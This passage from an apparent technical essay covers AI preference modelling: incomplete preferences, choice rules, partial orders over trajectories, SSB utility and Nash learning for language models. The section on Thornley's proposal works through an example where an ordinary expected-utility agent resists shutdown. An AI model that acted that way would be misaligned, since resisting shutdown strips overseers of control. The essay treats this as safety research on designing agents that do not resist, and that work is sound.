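As before, a gamble's utility is the average utility of its outcomes. The implications hold in one direction only, so u(A) > u(B) does not show that the person prefers A. Suppose the dispatcher ranks two routes only if one is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The sum of the two scores is 11 for Road, 10.5 for Canal, 10 for Park and 6 for Market, and this ordering agrees with all her preferences. Speed plus twice the safety score also agrees with them, but puts Park first with 16 and Road third with 14.

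Aumann's utility function corresponds to a compatible reward. If an agent chooses the available option with the highest utility, the dispatcher cannot prefer another available option, because any option the dispatcher preferred would have a higher utility. In a 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann reported that another of his theorems was false as stated, and showed that it holds under a stronger continuity condition or if a finite number of linear functions define the ordering.

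To preserve the gaps, a designer needs several utility functions. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if preferences over gambles satisfy the standard axioms except completeness, there is a set U of utility functions such that

A ≽ B exactly when the expected utility of A is at least that of B for every u in U

This is a multi-utility representation. The theorem covers infinitely many outcomes if they form a compact metric space, which roughly means that there are distances between outcomes and that, for any distance above zero, some finite group of outcomes includes one within that distance of each outcome. The set of utility functions is unique except for changes that leave every comparison the same, such as adding an average of two functions already in the set.

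For finitely many outcomes, the proof uses the same geometry as the exact test for Markov rewards. Each gamble is a list of probabilities. Let C be the set of differences A − B for all pairs with A ≽ B, together with their positive multiples. Independence ensures that a comparison depends only on this difference and, with transitivity, that the sum of any two members of C is also in C. Continuity ensures that C includes its boundary, so C is a closed convex cone. If A is not at least as good as B, then A − B lies outside C, and a hyperplane separates the two. The direction perpendicular to that hyperplane gives a utility function that agrees with all the person's comparisons but gives A a lower expected utility than B. Two gambles are therefore unranked exactly when some utility functions that agree with her comparisons put the first higher and others put the second higher.

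Suppose the dispatcher thinks that avoiding a crossing is worth between one and three minutes of delay, but cannot be more precise. Her set has one utility function for each number of minutes c from 1 to 3. Returns change linearly with c, so checking c = 1 and c = 3 is enough. Road's return is 11 and Park's is 9 at c = 1, but Road's is 5 and Park's is 7 at c = 3, so the routes are incomparable. The repair raises Road's returns to 11.1 and 5.1, which makes it better than the old Road but still incomparable with Park. Road would become better than Park if it took four minutes or less, and worse if it took eight or more.

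Being indifferent between two options is different from being unable to rank them. A coin toss between Road and Park averages 10 at c = 1 and 6 at c = 3, the same as Canal. The dispatcher is therefore indifferent between Canal and the coin toss, although she cannot rank Road against Park.

Not every incomplete ordering of gambles has such a set. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* shows that a standard continuity condition guarantees one if the space of gambles has countable dimension, but not if the dimension is uncountable. The dimension is countable if there are finitely many states and actions, every trajectory is finite, and each gamble has finitely many possible outcomes.

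Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, study a representation that gives each option an interval of utilities instead of a number. In an interval order, one option is better than another if its whole interval lies above the other's. Intervals are easier to handle than sets of utility functions, but they cannot represent a case in which neither route, after a small improvement, is better than the unimproved version of the other. Suppose Road and Park each get a minor repair, so that the new Road's interval lies above the old Road's and the new Park's lies above the old Park's. If the old Road's interval reaches at least as high as the old Park's, the new Road's interval lies above both, so the new Road is better than the old Park. Otherwise, by the same reasoning, the new Park is better than the old Road. With a set of utility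 functions, it is possible that neither repaired route is better than the other route before its repair.

### Choosing without a complete ranking

A set of utility functions often leaves several options open, so an agent also needs a rule for choosing among them. Amartya Sen argued in 1997 that when preferences are incomplete, it is rational to choose any undominated option, meaning any option such that the person prefers no other to it. With prices from 1 to 3, this rule excludes only Market.

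A stricter rule allows only options that are best according to at least one function in the set. Suppose the canal path is closed, and a path along the tram line takes eight and a half minutes with two crossings. Its returns are 9.5 at c = 1 and 5.5 at c = 3. It is undominated, because it beats Park at c = 1 and Road at c = 3. But Road or Park is better at every value of c, so the stricter rule excludes the tram path. A coin toss between Road and Park, which averages 10 at c = 1 and 6 at c = 3, is also better than the tram path at every value of c, so an agent that may randomise has no reason to take it.

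The economist Truman Bewley proposed that people keep to a default unless every function favours a change. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a similar rule to model a person supervising a robot. She keeps the status quo unless the robot's proposal passes a dominance test, such as being better on all her objectives. This is cautious, but it makes the result depend on the starting point. A robot that has either Road or Park as its default never switches to the other.

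Other rules first remove the dominated options and then apply a further criterion. Benavoli and colleagues note that choice in two stages like this can explain a variety of human behaviour. The further criterion could be the lowest return at any price, or the largest shortfall from the best route at the same price:

| Route | Return at c = 1 | Return at c = 3 | Lowest return | Largest shortfall |
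|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 11 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Canal | 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Park | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Park has the highest minimum return, while Canal has the smallest maximum shortfall. Both criteria use information that the dispatcher's preferences do not contain. The zero point of each utility function is arbitrary, so an engineer may subtract 5 from all returns at c = 1 without changing any of the dispatcher's comparisons. The lowest returns are then 5 for Road, 5 for Canal and 4 for Park, which moves Park from first place to last. Shortfalls do not depend on the zero points, but they depend on the units and can change when an option is added or removed. Without Park, the largest shortfall would be 1 for both Road and Canal, so the shortfall criterion would no longer favour Canal.

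### Partial orders over trajectories

In 2025, Drago and colleagues applied these ideas to trajectories, without assuming a hidden reward or a probability model of the person's answers. They asked how many utilities each trajectory needs so that one trajectory is at least as good as another exactly when each of its utilities is at least as high as the other's corresponding one.

The smallest sufficient number is the order dimension, the smallest number of complete rankings that agree only on the comparisons in the partial order. If the dispatcher puts Market last and cannot compare the other routes, two rankings are enough:

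- Road, Canal, Park, Market
- Park, Canal, Road, Market

Each pair among the first three routes appears in both orders across the rankings, so all the rankings have in common only that Market is last. Finding the smallest number of rankings needed to represent a partial order is NP-hard in general, and even deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a reasonable approximation.

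Drago and colleagues therefore give an efficient method that may use more utilities than necessary. It divides the trajectories into as few chains as possible, where a chain is a set in which every two trajectories are comparable. For each chain, it constructs a complete ranking that puts each member of the chain above every trajectory incomparable with it. Two incomparable trajectories belong to different chains, so each ranks above the other in the ranking for its own chain. The number of rankings, and so of utilities, equals the size of the largest set of mutually incomparable trajectories. A thousand mutually incomparable trajectories would therefore get a thousand utilities, although two are enough.

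A ranking of trajectories also leaves many policies unranked if chance affects what happens. Drago and colleagues say that one policy dominates another if it has a higher expected utility for every choice of utilities that represents the ordering of trajectories. In this example, adapted from theirs, the dispatcher ranks Park first, then Canal, Road and Market:

| | Park | Canal | Road | Market |
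|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under policy X | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Probability under policy Y | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

With utilities of 4, 3, 2 and 1, X averages 2.9 and Y averages 2.7. With utilities of 10, 9, 8 and 1, X averages 7.7 and Y averages 8.1. So neither policy dominates the other, even though the ranking of the routes is complete. Drago and colleagues prove that for a complete ranking, X weakly dominates Y exactly when, for every n, X is at least as likely as Y to produce one of the n best trajectories. Here X meets this condition for the best route and the best two, but its probability of producing one of the best three is only 0.8, compared with 0.9 for Y.

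If the ordering of trajectories is partial, X must pass this test for every complete ranking that extends it. The number of such rankings can be enormous, and Drago and colleagues conjecture that the problem is computationally hard. The conjecture appears to be wrong if the trajectories can be listed. The test only concerns sets in which every trajectory better than a member is also a member. Finding the set on which X falls furthest behind Y is a maximum-closure problem, which standard network-flow algorithms solve in polynomial time. The practical obstacle is listing the trajectories, because their number grows exponentially with their length.

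A designer would still like per-step rewards for training an agent. Drago and colleagues choose the utilities and several Markov rewards together so that the returns match the utilities as closely as possible. If each trajectory has m utilities and the sum of the squared errors is η, the loss from using the rewards instead is at most 2√(mη). This guarantee is weak unless the fit is very good. In the two-state task where the agent should use each action once, let the utility be 1 for ab and ba and 0 for aa and bb. The best approximation gives all four trajectories a return of ½, so η = 1 and the bound is 2, even though no policy could lose more than 1.

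### Learning from four possible answers

In 2026, Drago and colleagues studied how to learn several rewards from a person who can call a pair of trajectories incomparable. They say a person may give that answer either because she has too little information or the question is unclear, or because she sees a conflict between objectives. Their method assumes that the reason is a conflict, and it requires the engineer to know the number of objectives, d.

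Let δ be the list of differences between the two trajectories' utilities, with one entry per objective. Drago and colleagues require the most probable answer to be:

- "first better" if the first trajectory is far ahead on every objective, and "second better" if it is far behind on every objective
- "equivalent" if the trajectories are equal on every objective
- "incomparable" if each trajectory is far ahead on some objective

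They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a convex loss for every answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the person's answer, and it is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two points on it. In some pairs, the first trajectory gains as much speed as it loses in safety, or the reverse. When these differences are large, "incomparable" must be the most probable answer, and when they are zero, "equivalent" must be. The loss for "incomparable" therefore tends to be low at both extremes and higher in the middle, and a convex function cannot have this shape. If the probability of "incomparable" were instead constant across these pairs, the other three answers could not all have convex losses and still meet the requirements.

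With a convex loss, an algorithm that improves the fit step by step cannot get stuck at a solution worse than the best one. The Bradley–Terry model has a convex loss if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and allowing "incomparable" as an answer gives up that convexity. This matters less for neural networks, since their losses are not convex in the network's weights even under the Bradley–Terry model.

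Drago and colleagues then propose a multi-objective Bradley–Terry model, which assigns a score to each answer:

- First better: (δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- Second better: −(δ₁ + … + δ_d)/2
- Equivalent: α
- Incomparable: γ·√d·std(δ) + β

Here std(δ) is the standard deviation of the differences, γ sets how sensitive the person is to conflict, and α and β set how readily she calls options equivalent or incomparable. An answer's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each of the four answers' scores. With one objective and only the two "better" answers, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

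With the speed and safety scores as utilities, and α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, δ for Road against Park is (4, −3), and "incomparable" has a probability of about 70 per cent. For Road against Market, δ is (5, 0), and "Road better" has a probability of about 58 per cent. Market is better in no respect, but "incomparable" still has a probability of about 28 per cent, because the standard deviation measures how much the differences vary, whether or not they have opposite signs. If γ were above about 0.71, "incomparable" would be the most probable answer for this pair. Drago and colleagues show that a clear advantage on every objective reliably makes "better" more probable than "incomparable" only for a limited range of γ, and that with four or more objectives no γ meets both this condition and the original requirements.

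The model also fits small improvements poorly. When the repaired Road is compared with the old one, δ is (0.1, 0), and the most probable answer is "equivalent", at about 47 per cent. In the small-improvement argument, however, the dispatcher is assumed to recognise the repaired route as better. The model would reproduce that answer only if its utilities were so sensitive that a six-second gain counted as a large difference.

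Even unlimited data would not determine the objectives completely. The probabilities depend only on the sum of the differences and their standard deviation. Data can therefore identify the sum of a trajectory's utilities, up to a constant, but cannot separate the person's sensitivity to conflict from the size of the conflict. With two objectives, the only other ambiguity is which objective is which. With three, the differences (3, 0, 0) and (−1, 2, 2) have the same sum and standard deviation, so they give the same probabilities for all four answers, even though the objectives conflict only in the second case, where the trajectory is worse on one of them.

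This limits what an agent can learn to do. A policy that is best for the sum of the true objectives is also best for the sum of the learned ones. With two objectives, the policies that are best for some weighting of the learned objectives are also best for some weighting of the true ones, though the method may miss others. With three, the guarantee is only approximate for weightings far from equal, and with more than three there is no useful guarantee. Drago and colleagues illustrate their results in a simulated grid, so whether people use the fourth answer as the model assumes still has to be tested.

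### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes deliberately giving an agent incomplete preferences so that it does not resist being shut down. An agent with complete preferences is indifferent between a short trajectory and a long one only if they are exactly equally good, so any small improvement to the long one gives it a reason to avoid shutdown, and any small improvement to the short one gives it a reason to seek shutdown. Thornley wants the agent to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths. This gap in preferences is much wider than the dispatcher's because no improvement to either trajectory, however large, would create a preference.

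Thornley defines preference by behaviour. The agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A over B, and it has no preference if it chooses between them at random. The proposal, together with further conditions, implies that the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each run length is. Suppose a short run has a utility of 5 and a long run 12, and resisting shutdown lowers the utility of either by 0.1. The probability of a short run is 90 per cent if the agent allows shutdown and 10 per cent if it resists. An ordinary agent resists, because that raises its expected utility from 5.7 to 11.2. An agent that gives both lengths a fixed weight of one half allows shutdown, because it compares 8.5 for allowing it with 8.4 for resisting.

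The argument depends on resistance making a run worse for the agent than other runs of the same length. If resistance made no difference to how good those runs were, the agent would have no preference against it and might resist by chance. If resistance made them better, the agent would prefer to resist.

Thornley trains such an agent by lowering its reward when it repeatedly chooses the same length and by preventing it from remembering its earlier choices. Suppose each of two runs earns a reward of 1, but the second earns only 0.9 if it repeats the first run's length. An agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.9. An agent that picks each length with equal probability repeats itself half the time and earns 1.95 on average. Without memory it cannot do better, so it learns to choose at random.

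Thornley and co-workers tested this method on simple agents that collected coins in small simulated grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. The agents learned to vary the length of their runs while still collecting coins effectively for each length. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce such preferences in simple agents, but weaker evidence about advanced agents, which might work out their earlier choices from other clues.

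### The objection that someone must still choose

The robot has to take some route even if the dispatcher is undecided. If it always takes Road, it behaves as if it ranked Road first, so a defender of scalar reward may ask what the gap in the dispatcher's ranking adds. An engineer could pick any reward function from her set, say the one for c = 2, and the robot would never choose a route when she prefers another.

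One reply is that treating such a choice as a preference distorts what an engineer learns about other comparisons. Benavoli and colleagues model a person who has two clear objectives and, when forced to choose, combines them with a weight that varies between occasions. Suppose the dispatcher's weight on speed averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, with the rest on safety. She picks Road over Park whenever her weight on speed is above 3/7, which happens about 76 per cent of the time. But she always picks the repaired Road over the old one, because it is faster and no less safe.

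A Bradley–Terry model based on the average of her speed and safety scores cannot fit both results. If its scale fits the 76 per cent for Road over Park, it predicts only about 53 per cent for the repaired Road over the old one, because the difference in average score is one tenth as large. Under this model, she seems to make random errors even though she judges every clear case correctly.

Allowing for incomparable options can also affect whether a robot accepts supervision. In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the robot can carry out a plan, drop it or let a person decide. If the robot is certain of the person's utility function and believes that she sometimes errs, it never lets her decide, because doing so can only make the expected result worse. If she may call options incomparable, her forced choices no longer look like errors, and letting her decide is not a dominated option. Benavoli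 and colleagues therefore argue that engineers must allow incomplete preferences. Their model gives a good reason to do so, but part of the problem comes from the robot's certainty. A robot that is uncertain about her utility function may let her decide even if it mistakes her indecision for error.

A second reply is that someone must choose, but the engineer can leave the choice to someone else, who can make it after training. An engineer who fixes c = 2 makes the choice for every future trip. An agent with a set of utilities can instead rule out Market and let the dispatcher choose among the other routes on the day, when she may know that a school is closing early or that the parcel contains medicine. This works for a few deliveries, but an agent that makes thousands of decisions an hour needs a rule it can apply by itself. If that rule is a fixed weighting of the objectives, the agent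 behaves exactly like one with a scalar utility. Under a default rule, its choices also depend on where it starts, which raises the separate question of whether someone could exploit it through a series of trades.

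## The view that preferences should be modelled pair by pair, without transitivity

Advocates of pairwise modelling accept that people can answer every comparison (completeness), but not that the answers must fit a ranking (transitivity), so they replace the score for each option with a function of two options.

### A utility function with two arguments

The mathematician Peter Fishburn developed this idea for gambles in *Nontransitive measurable utility* (1982). Expected-utility theory compares two gambles p and q by the difference u(p) − u(q). Fishburn replaced the difference with a single function φ(p, q), so that p is better than q exactly when φ(p, q) is above zero. Two properties define such a function, as *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* sets out:

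- Skew-symmetry: φ(p, q) = −φ(q, p), so swapping the gambles reverses the sign.
- Bilinearity: φ is linear in each gamble separately. If the gambles have finitely many outcomes, φ(p, q) is the average of φ(x, y) when chance draws x from p and y from q independently.

Economists call this skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility. Expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q). According to *SSB utility theory* (1984), the general theory keeps continuity, convexity and monotonicity but drops transitivity and independence. By convexity, a person who prefers one gamble to each of two others also prefers it to any mixture of those two. The function φ is unique except for its unit, and its zero point is fixed because zero means a tie.

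For the same reason, φ cannot distinguish a tie from incomparability. Nishimura and Ok proposed a representation that allows both incomparability and cycles, but Bosi, Estevan and Zuanon (2024), in *Partial Representations of Orderings*, consider it hard to use because it requires a set of sets of utility functions.

### A cycle that no scores fit

Suppose a delivery company shows residents recordings of three robot trips, two at a time. The preference function P(x, y) is the share of residents who prefer x to y:

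P(A, B) = 0.9, P(B, C) = 0.8, P(C, A) = 0.6

Each trip beats one of the others, meaning that more than half of the residents prefer it. These preferences form a cycle, so no set of scores can match all of them. The Bradley–Terry model also fits the sizes of the majorities poorly. Under the model, the product of the odds around any cycle is 1, but the odds around this cycle are 9, 4 and 1.5, and their product is 54.

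An engineer can still fit Bradley–Terry scores, but which option scores highest depends on how often residents compared each pair. A scores highest if they compared all pairs equally often, but C does if they compared C with A more than 3.5 times as often as each of the other pairs. With unlimited data, a flexible enough pairwise model gives an estimate of P(A, B) that does not depend on how often people compared other pairs. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) see this as an advantage of pairwise models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*. They acknowledge that the estimate can depend on those frequencies when data is limited, because estimates are less accurate where comparisons are rare.

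Setting φ(x, y) = 2P(x, y) − 1 turns the shares into an SSB function, with φ(A, B) = 0.8, φ(B, C) = 0.6 and φ(C, A) = 0.2. Under this function, one lottery over trips beats another if a trip drawn from the first is preferred more than half the time to a trip drawn from the second.

Independence fails here. A beats B, but a coin toss between A and C only ties with a coin toss between B and C, because (0.8 − 0.2 − 0.6 + 0)/4 = 0. If both lotteries give C more than half the probability, the lottery with B wins.

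There is also a lottery that nothing beats. Let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three trips. The lottery ties with each trip if

- against A: −0.8b + 0.2c = 0, so c = 4b
- against B: 0.8a − 0.6c = 0, so a = 0.75c = 3b
- against C: −0.2a + 0.6b = 0, which also gives a = 3b

The probabilities are therefore in the ratio 3 : 1 : 4, which makes them 3/8, 1/8 and 1/2. The win rates confirm this:

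| Opponent | A drawn (3/8) | B drawn (1/8) | C drawn (1/2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/8 × 0.5 = 0.1875 | 1/8 × 0.1 = 0.0125 | 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B | 3/8 × 0.9 = 0.3375 | 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.0625 | 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 3/8 × 0.4 = 0.15 | 1/8 × 0.8 = 0.1 | 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.5 |

A lottery that ties with every trip also ties with every mixture of trips. In a cycle of three, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin between A and B is the largest, so C has the highest probability, although it has the lowest average win rate against the other two.

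### Why such a lottery always exists

A lottery that wins at least half the time against every option is called a von Neumann winner, a term from *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015). *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) calls it a minimax winner and credits the idea to several earlier authors, including Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Fishburn in 1984.

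Dudík and colleagues prove that a von Neumann winner exists for every preference function on finitely many options. Suppose two players each choose a lottery, w and u, and the first player wins φ(w, u) from the second. If the second player has to reveal his lottery first, the first player can copy it and get zero, so he cannot hold her below zero. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that it makes no difference who reveals first when both players may randomise. The first player therefore has a lottery that guarantees her at least zero whatever the second player chooses, so it wins at least half the time against any other lottery.

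The von Neumann winner also has properties that voting theorists look for. If one option beats each of the others, it is the only von Neumann winner. A reward that fits the majority preferences would then also rank it first.

Adding copies of an option does not change the result, except to split that option's probability among the copies. Dudík and colleagues point out that two well-known voting rules lack this property. The Borda rule picks the option with the highest win rate against a random opponent. Here that option is A, but if the company adds two recordings identical to C, the winner changes to B. The Copeland rule picks the option that beats the most others, and adding a single copy of C makes B the winner. Copies matter for language models because they often produce many responses that differ only in wording.

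Swamy and colleagues add that if two populations share a von Neumann winner, it is also a winner for the merged population. This follows from bilinearity, since a lottery that wins at least half the time against every alternative in each population also does so in any weighted average of the two. An engineer can therefore pool two comparison datasets without losing a von Neumann winner they share.

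### Policies that meet in the same situation

A policy's choice can depend on the situation, such as the errand or a user's prompt. Dudík and colleagues compare two policies' responses to the same situation, then average these comparisons over situations. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) uses the same formula for uncertain events. If f(s) and g(s) are the results of two acts in state s, then f is better than g exactly when the average of φ(f(s), g(s)) over the states is positive.

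Pairwise comparison can distinguish policies that produce the same results equally often. Suppose there are three equally common errands, and residents judge trips the same way on all of them. One policy makes trips A, B and C in order across the errands, and another makes B, C and A. Each policy makes every trip one third of the time, but the first wins on every errand because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Its average win rate is about 77 per cent. Any reward function that assigns each trip a fixed value would give both policies the same average reward.

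Planning is also harder without transitivity. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) shows that linear programming can find the best choice if the designer first lists complete plans in a table. If preferences are transitive, the designer can instead work backwards from the last decision, but if they are cyclic, the best way to finish a trip can depend on how the competing policy behaves.

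### Self-play over trajectories

The number of trajectories is usually far too large for a table. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) credits Wang and co-workers with first studying how to learn a policy whose trajectories people prefer to those of any other policy. Swamy and colleagues turn this problem into ordinary reinforcement learning by holding the competing policy fixed for one round at a time. A trajectory's margin against a fixed policy is a single number, so it is a utility:

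rₜ(ξ) = average of 2P(ξ, ξ′) − 1, with ξ′ drawn from the current policy πₜ

The agent improves its policy a little using this utility, and then the competing policy is replaced with the new one. If h is the history so far and a is an action, the update is

πₜ₊₁(a | h) ∝ πₜ(a | h) · exp(η · Aₜ(h, a))

Here Aₜ(h, a) is the gain in expected margin from taking action a next instead of following the current policy, and η sets the size of the change. The symbol ∝ means the agent rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to one. Because P compares whole trajectories, it can depend on their history.

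In the example with three trips, suppose an agent starts by choosing each trip with equal probability. A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, B about 47 per cent and C about 43 per cent, so the agent raises A's probability. Once A has a probability of 70 per cent and the others have 15 per cent each, C wins 52.5 per cent, because most of its comparisons are against A. The agent then raises C's probability, which raises B's win rate. The policy can keep cycling around the von Neumann winner without converging to it, but the average of the policies over all rounds approaches it.

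Earlier methods used two competing agents. Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough. The game is symmetric, so two agents with the same starting policy and learning rule would make identical changes.

Their guarantee is loose. For trajectories of H steps with n possible actions per step, the average policy after T rounds is within 8H√(ln n / T) of a von Neumann winner. With 20 steps and two actions, reducing this bound to 0.1 takes about 1.8 million rounds. When one option clearly beats all others, the error shrinks as 1/T instead of 1/√T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

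In the practical version, the agent makes a trip and is rewarded with the trip's average margin against a queue of 10 to 100 recent trips. The algorithm divides this reward equally among the steps, which leaves the trip's total unchanged, and passes the per-step rewards to a standard learning method.

Swamy and colleagues tested self-play on a simulated four-legged robot with a cyclic preference. Each final position lost to positions in the 45-degree slice ahead of it, and within a slice, positions further from the centre were better. During training, the robot's final positions traced full circles, as a von Neumann winner would require on average. This shows that self-play can handle cyclic preferences over trajectories, but the final positions varied because the policy kept changing, and any single policy from training might still lose to an alternative.

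### Nash learning for language models

Munos and colleagues apply the same idea to language models. Their preference model takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. They look for a policy that no other policy beats. In game theory, two players who both use such a policy are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by switching to another policy.

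They also penalise both players for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model before this training, because the preference model is most reliable for responses like those it was trained on. The penalty is τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. With this penalty, the game has exactly one equilibrium.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a mixture of itself and the reference:

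- Competing policy: π′(y) ∝ πₜ(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ)
- Update: πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π′(y) · exp(η · P(y, π′))

Here P(y, π′) is the probability that response y is preferred to a response drawn from π′. Suppose μ gives the three trips equal probability, the policy starts at μ, and η = 1. The first update then changes the probabilities to about 36.7, 32.2 and 31.1 per cent.

After T updates with suitable step sizes, the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy rather than an average of the policies, so the engineer does not have to store earlier copies of a large model.

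The penalty changes the solution, however. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, describe the equilibrium with an equation that is equivalent to

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y, π)/τ)

Later algorithms, including MPO and EGPO from 2025, aim for the same solution. With τ = 0.1 and a uniform μ, the policy chooses the three trips with probabilities of about 48, 16 and 36 per cent, and A beats it about 53 per cent of the time. The penalised equilibrium is therefore not a von Neumann winner in general, although a smaller τ brings it closer to one. The properties above need separate proofs for it.

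In a summarisation experiment, Munos and colleagues varied how much weight the competing policy gave to the initial model. Weights between 0.125 and 0.375 gave the best results, as judged by another language model, PaLM 2 Large. A policy trained with a weight of 0.125 won 59 per cent of comparisons against a policy trained by pure self-play and 84 per cent against one trained only to beat the initial model. Verdicts from a single automated judge are limited evidence about human preferences, but the second result shows that it is much easier to beat one fixed competitor than to be hard to beat.

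Swamy and colleagues' method shares the name *self-play preference optimization* with a separate method for language models, described in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024). *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models, which produce an image through a sequence of denoising steps. It treats this sequence as a trajectory but assumes that preferences depend only on the final image.

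### Preferences as products of vectors

A model that reads two responses together has to run once per pair. Comparing every pair among 1,000 responses therefore takes 499,500 runs, even with each pair in only one order. The answer can also depend on which response comes first. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids both problems by assigning a vector to each response, which takes 1,000 runs, and comparing the vectors with a formula that takes little compute. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this model as a modern version of the skew-symmetric bilinear approach.

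With two numbers per response, v = (v₁, v₂), the score of response i against response j is

s(i, j) = vᵢ₁vⱼ₂ − vᵢ₂vⱼ₁

The logistic function, also used in the Bradley–Terry model, turns the score s into a probability. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities add up to one. If the second number is 1 for every response, s is the difference between the first numbers, and the model is the same as Bradley–Terry.

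The score is Lᵢ · Lⱼ · sin(θⱼ − θᵢ), where L is a vector's length and θ is its angle. The three trips fit this form if A, B and C have angles of 0, 120 and 240 degrees and lengths of about 0.86, 2.95 and 0.54. A's score against B is then 0.86 × 2.95 × sin 120° ≈ 2.2, which gives a probability of 0.9 that A is preferred. Vectors with more than two numbers are split into pairs, and the scores from the pairs are added. Zhang and colleagues prove that k pairs are enough to represent any preferences among k responses.

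Vectors with fewer dimensions can represent fewer patterns of preference. Suppose a fourth trip, D, beats all three trips in the cycle. In two dimensions, D can beat only trips whose vectors lie within the 180 degrees counterclockwise from its own. Vectors within one half of the circle cannot form a cycle, so two dimensions cannot represent these preferences. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) extends this argument to longer vectors whose pairs of numbers all repeat the same cycle. With four dimensions, an engineer can use two for the cycle and the other two for an ordinary score, and give D a high score.

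*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* explicitly divides preferences this way, into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In the example, A, B and C could have scores of about 0.60, −0.27 and −0.33, and a constant 1.33 is added when each trip is compared with the next one in the cycle. For A against B, this gives 0.87 + 1.33 = 2.2, as before. The constant is larger than any difference between the scores, so the cycle accounts for most of the pattern.

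### Recent guarantees for learning and convergence

Learning from people is harder than solving a known game, because the algorithm has to estimate the preferences as it goes. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, study the case where each response has d known features and an unknown skew-symmetric matrix Θ determines preferences:

P(y, y′) = m(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′))

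Here φ(y) is the list of features of y, and m is a function such as the logistic function. They prove that when the game includes a penalty like the one in Nash learning, the loss from using an estimated Θ is at most proportional to the square of the estimation error.

From this they derive two bounds on regret, the total loss during learning. An algorithm that always plays the equilibrium of its current estimate has regret of order d⁴(log T)² after T rounds. This bound grows by a factor of four between a thousand and a million rounds, but with 1,000 features d⁴ is a trillion. A second algorithm, which explores first and then commits to one policy, has regret of order √(rT), where 2r is the largest possible rank of Θ. This bound does not grow with d, so it is better when there are many features but only a few patterns of preference among them.

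Both results assume that the responses used for exploration vary in every direction of the feature space. Lee and colleagues also assume that the algorithm can compute the equilibrium for any estimate of Θ, which is difficult for a large language model.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) proves that a mirror-descent algorithm of the same type as Nash-MD converges faster when preferences are closer to a score model. If the departure from additive preferences is small enough, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor with each update, even without a penalty on the size of the change. An engineer who allows for cycles may therefore lose little speed when cycles are rare.

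*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged. For each prompt, it samples N responses, compares all pairs and finds the equilibrium over that sample by linear programming or by self-play with simple updates. Both methods have error bounds of the same order, and the number of comparisons grows as N².

### Objections to choosing by lottery

A dispatcher with one parcel to send may object to choosing by lottery, because if it picks B, 90 per cent of residents would have preferred A. The lottery's guarantee of at least 50 per cent support against every alternative applies only before the draw. But every fixed choice also loses to some alternative. The best fixed choice is A, and only 40 per cent of residents prefer it to C. The lottery's advantage is modest, and a dispatcher who values predictable routes could reasonably choose A.

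Lotteries make more sense for a language model that answers the same question many times. In an example from Munos and colleagues, one group of people prefers y₂ to y₁, another prefers y₁ to y₃ and a third prefers y₃ to y₂, and each group is indifferent about the other pairs. If the first group makes up 31.3 per cent of the population and the other two 34.3 per cent each, the von Neumann winner gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities of 34.3, 34.3 and 31.3 per cent. An agent that maximises a Bradley–Terry reward always gives y₁. If the first group grows slightly above one third, the agent switches entirely to y₂, while the lottery hardly changes.

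This example overstates the contrast with standard practice, where engineers penalise a reward-maximising model for moving away from its reference policy, which makes its responses change gradually too. A lottery also does not match responses to users, so a model that can tell which group a user belongs to can do better by giving the response that group prefers.

Horwitz and colleagues object to averaging wins, because a response that some people strongly prefer and others strongly reject can have the same average win rate as one that nearly everybody accepts. They propose replacing the average with a risk measure that gives more weight to bad results, and prove that an agent can still find the equilibrium by playing against itself.

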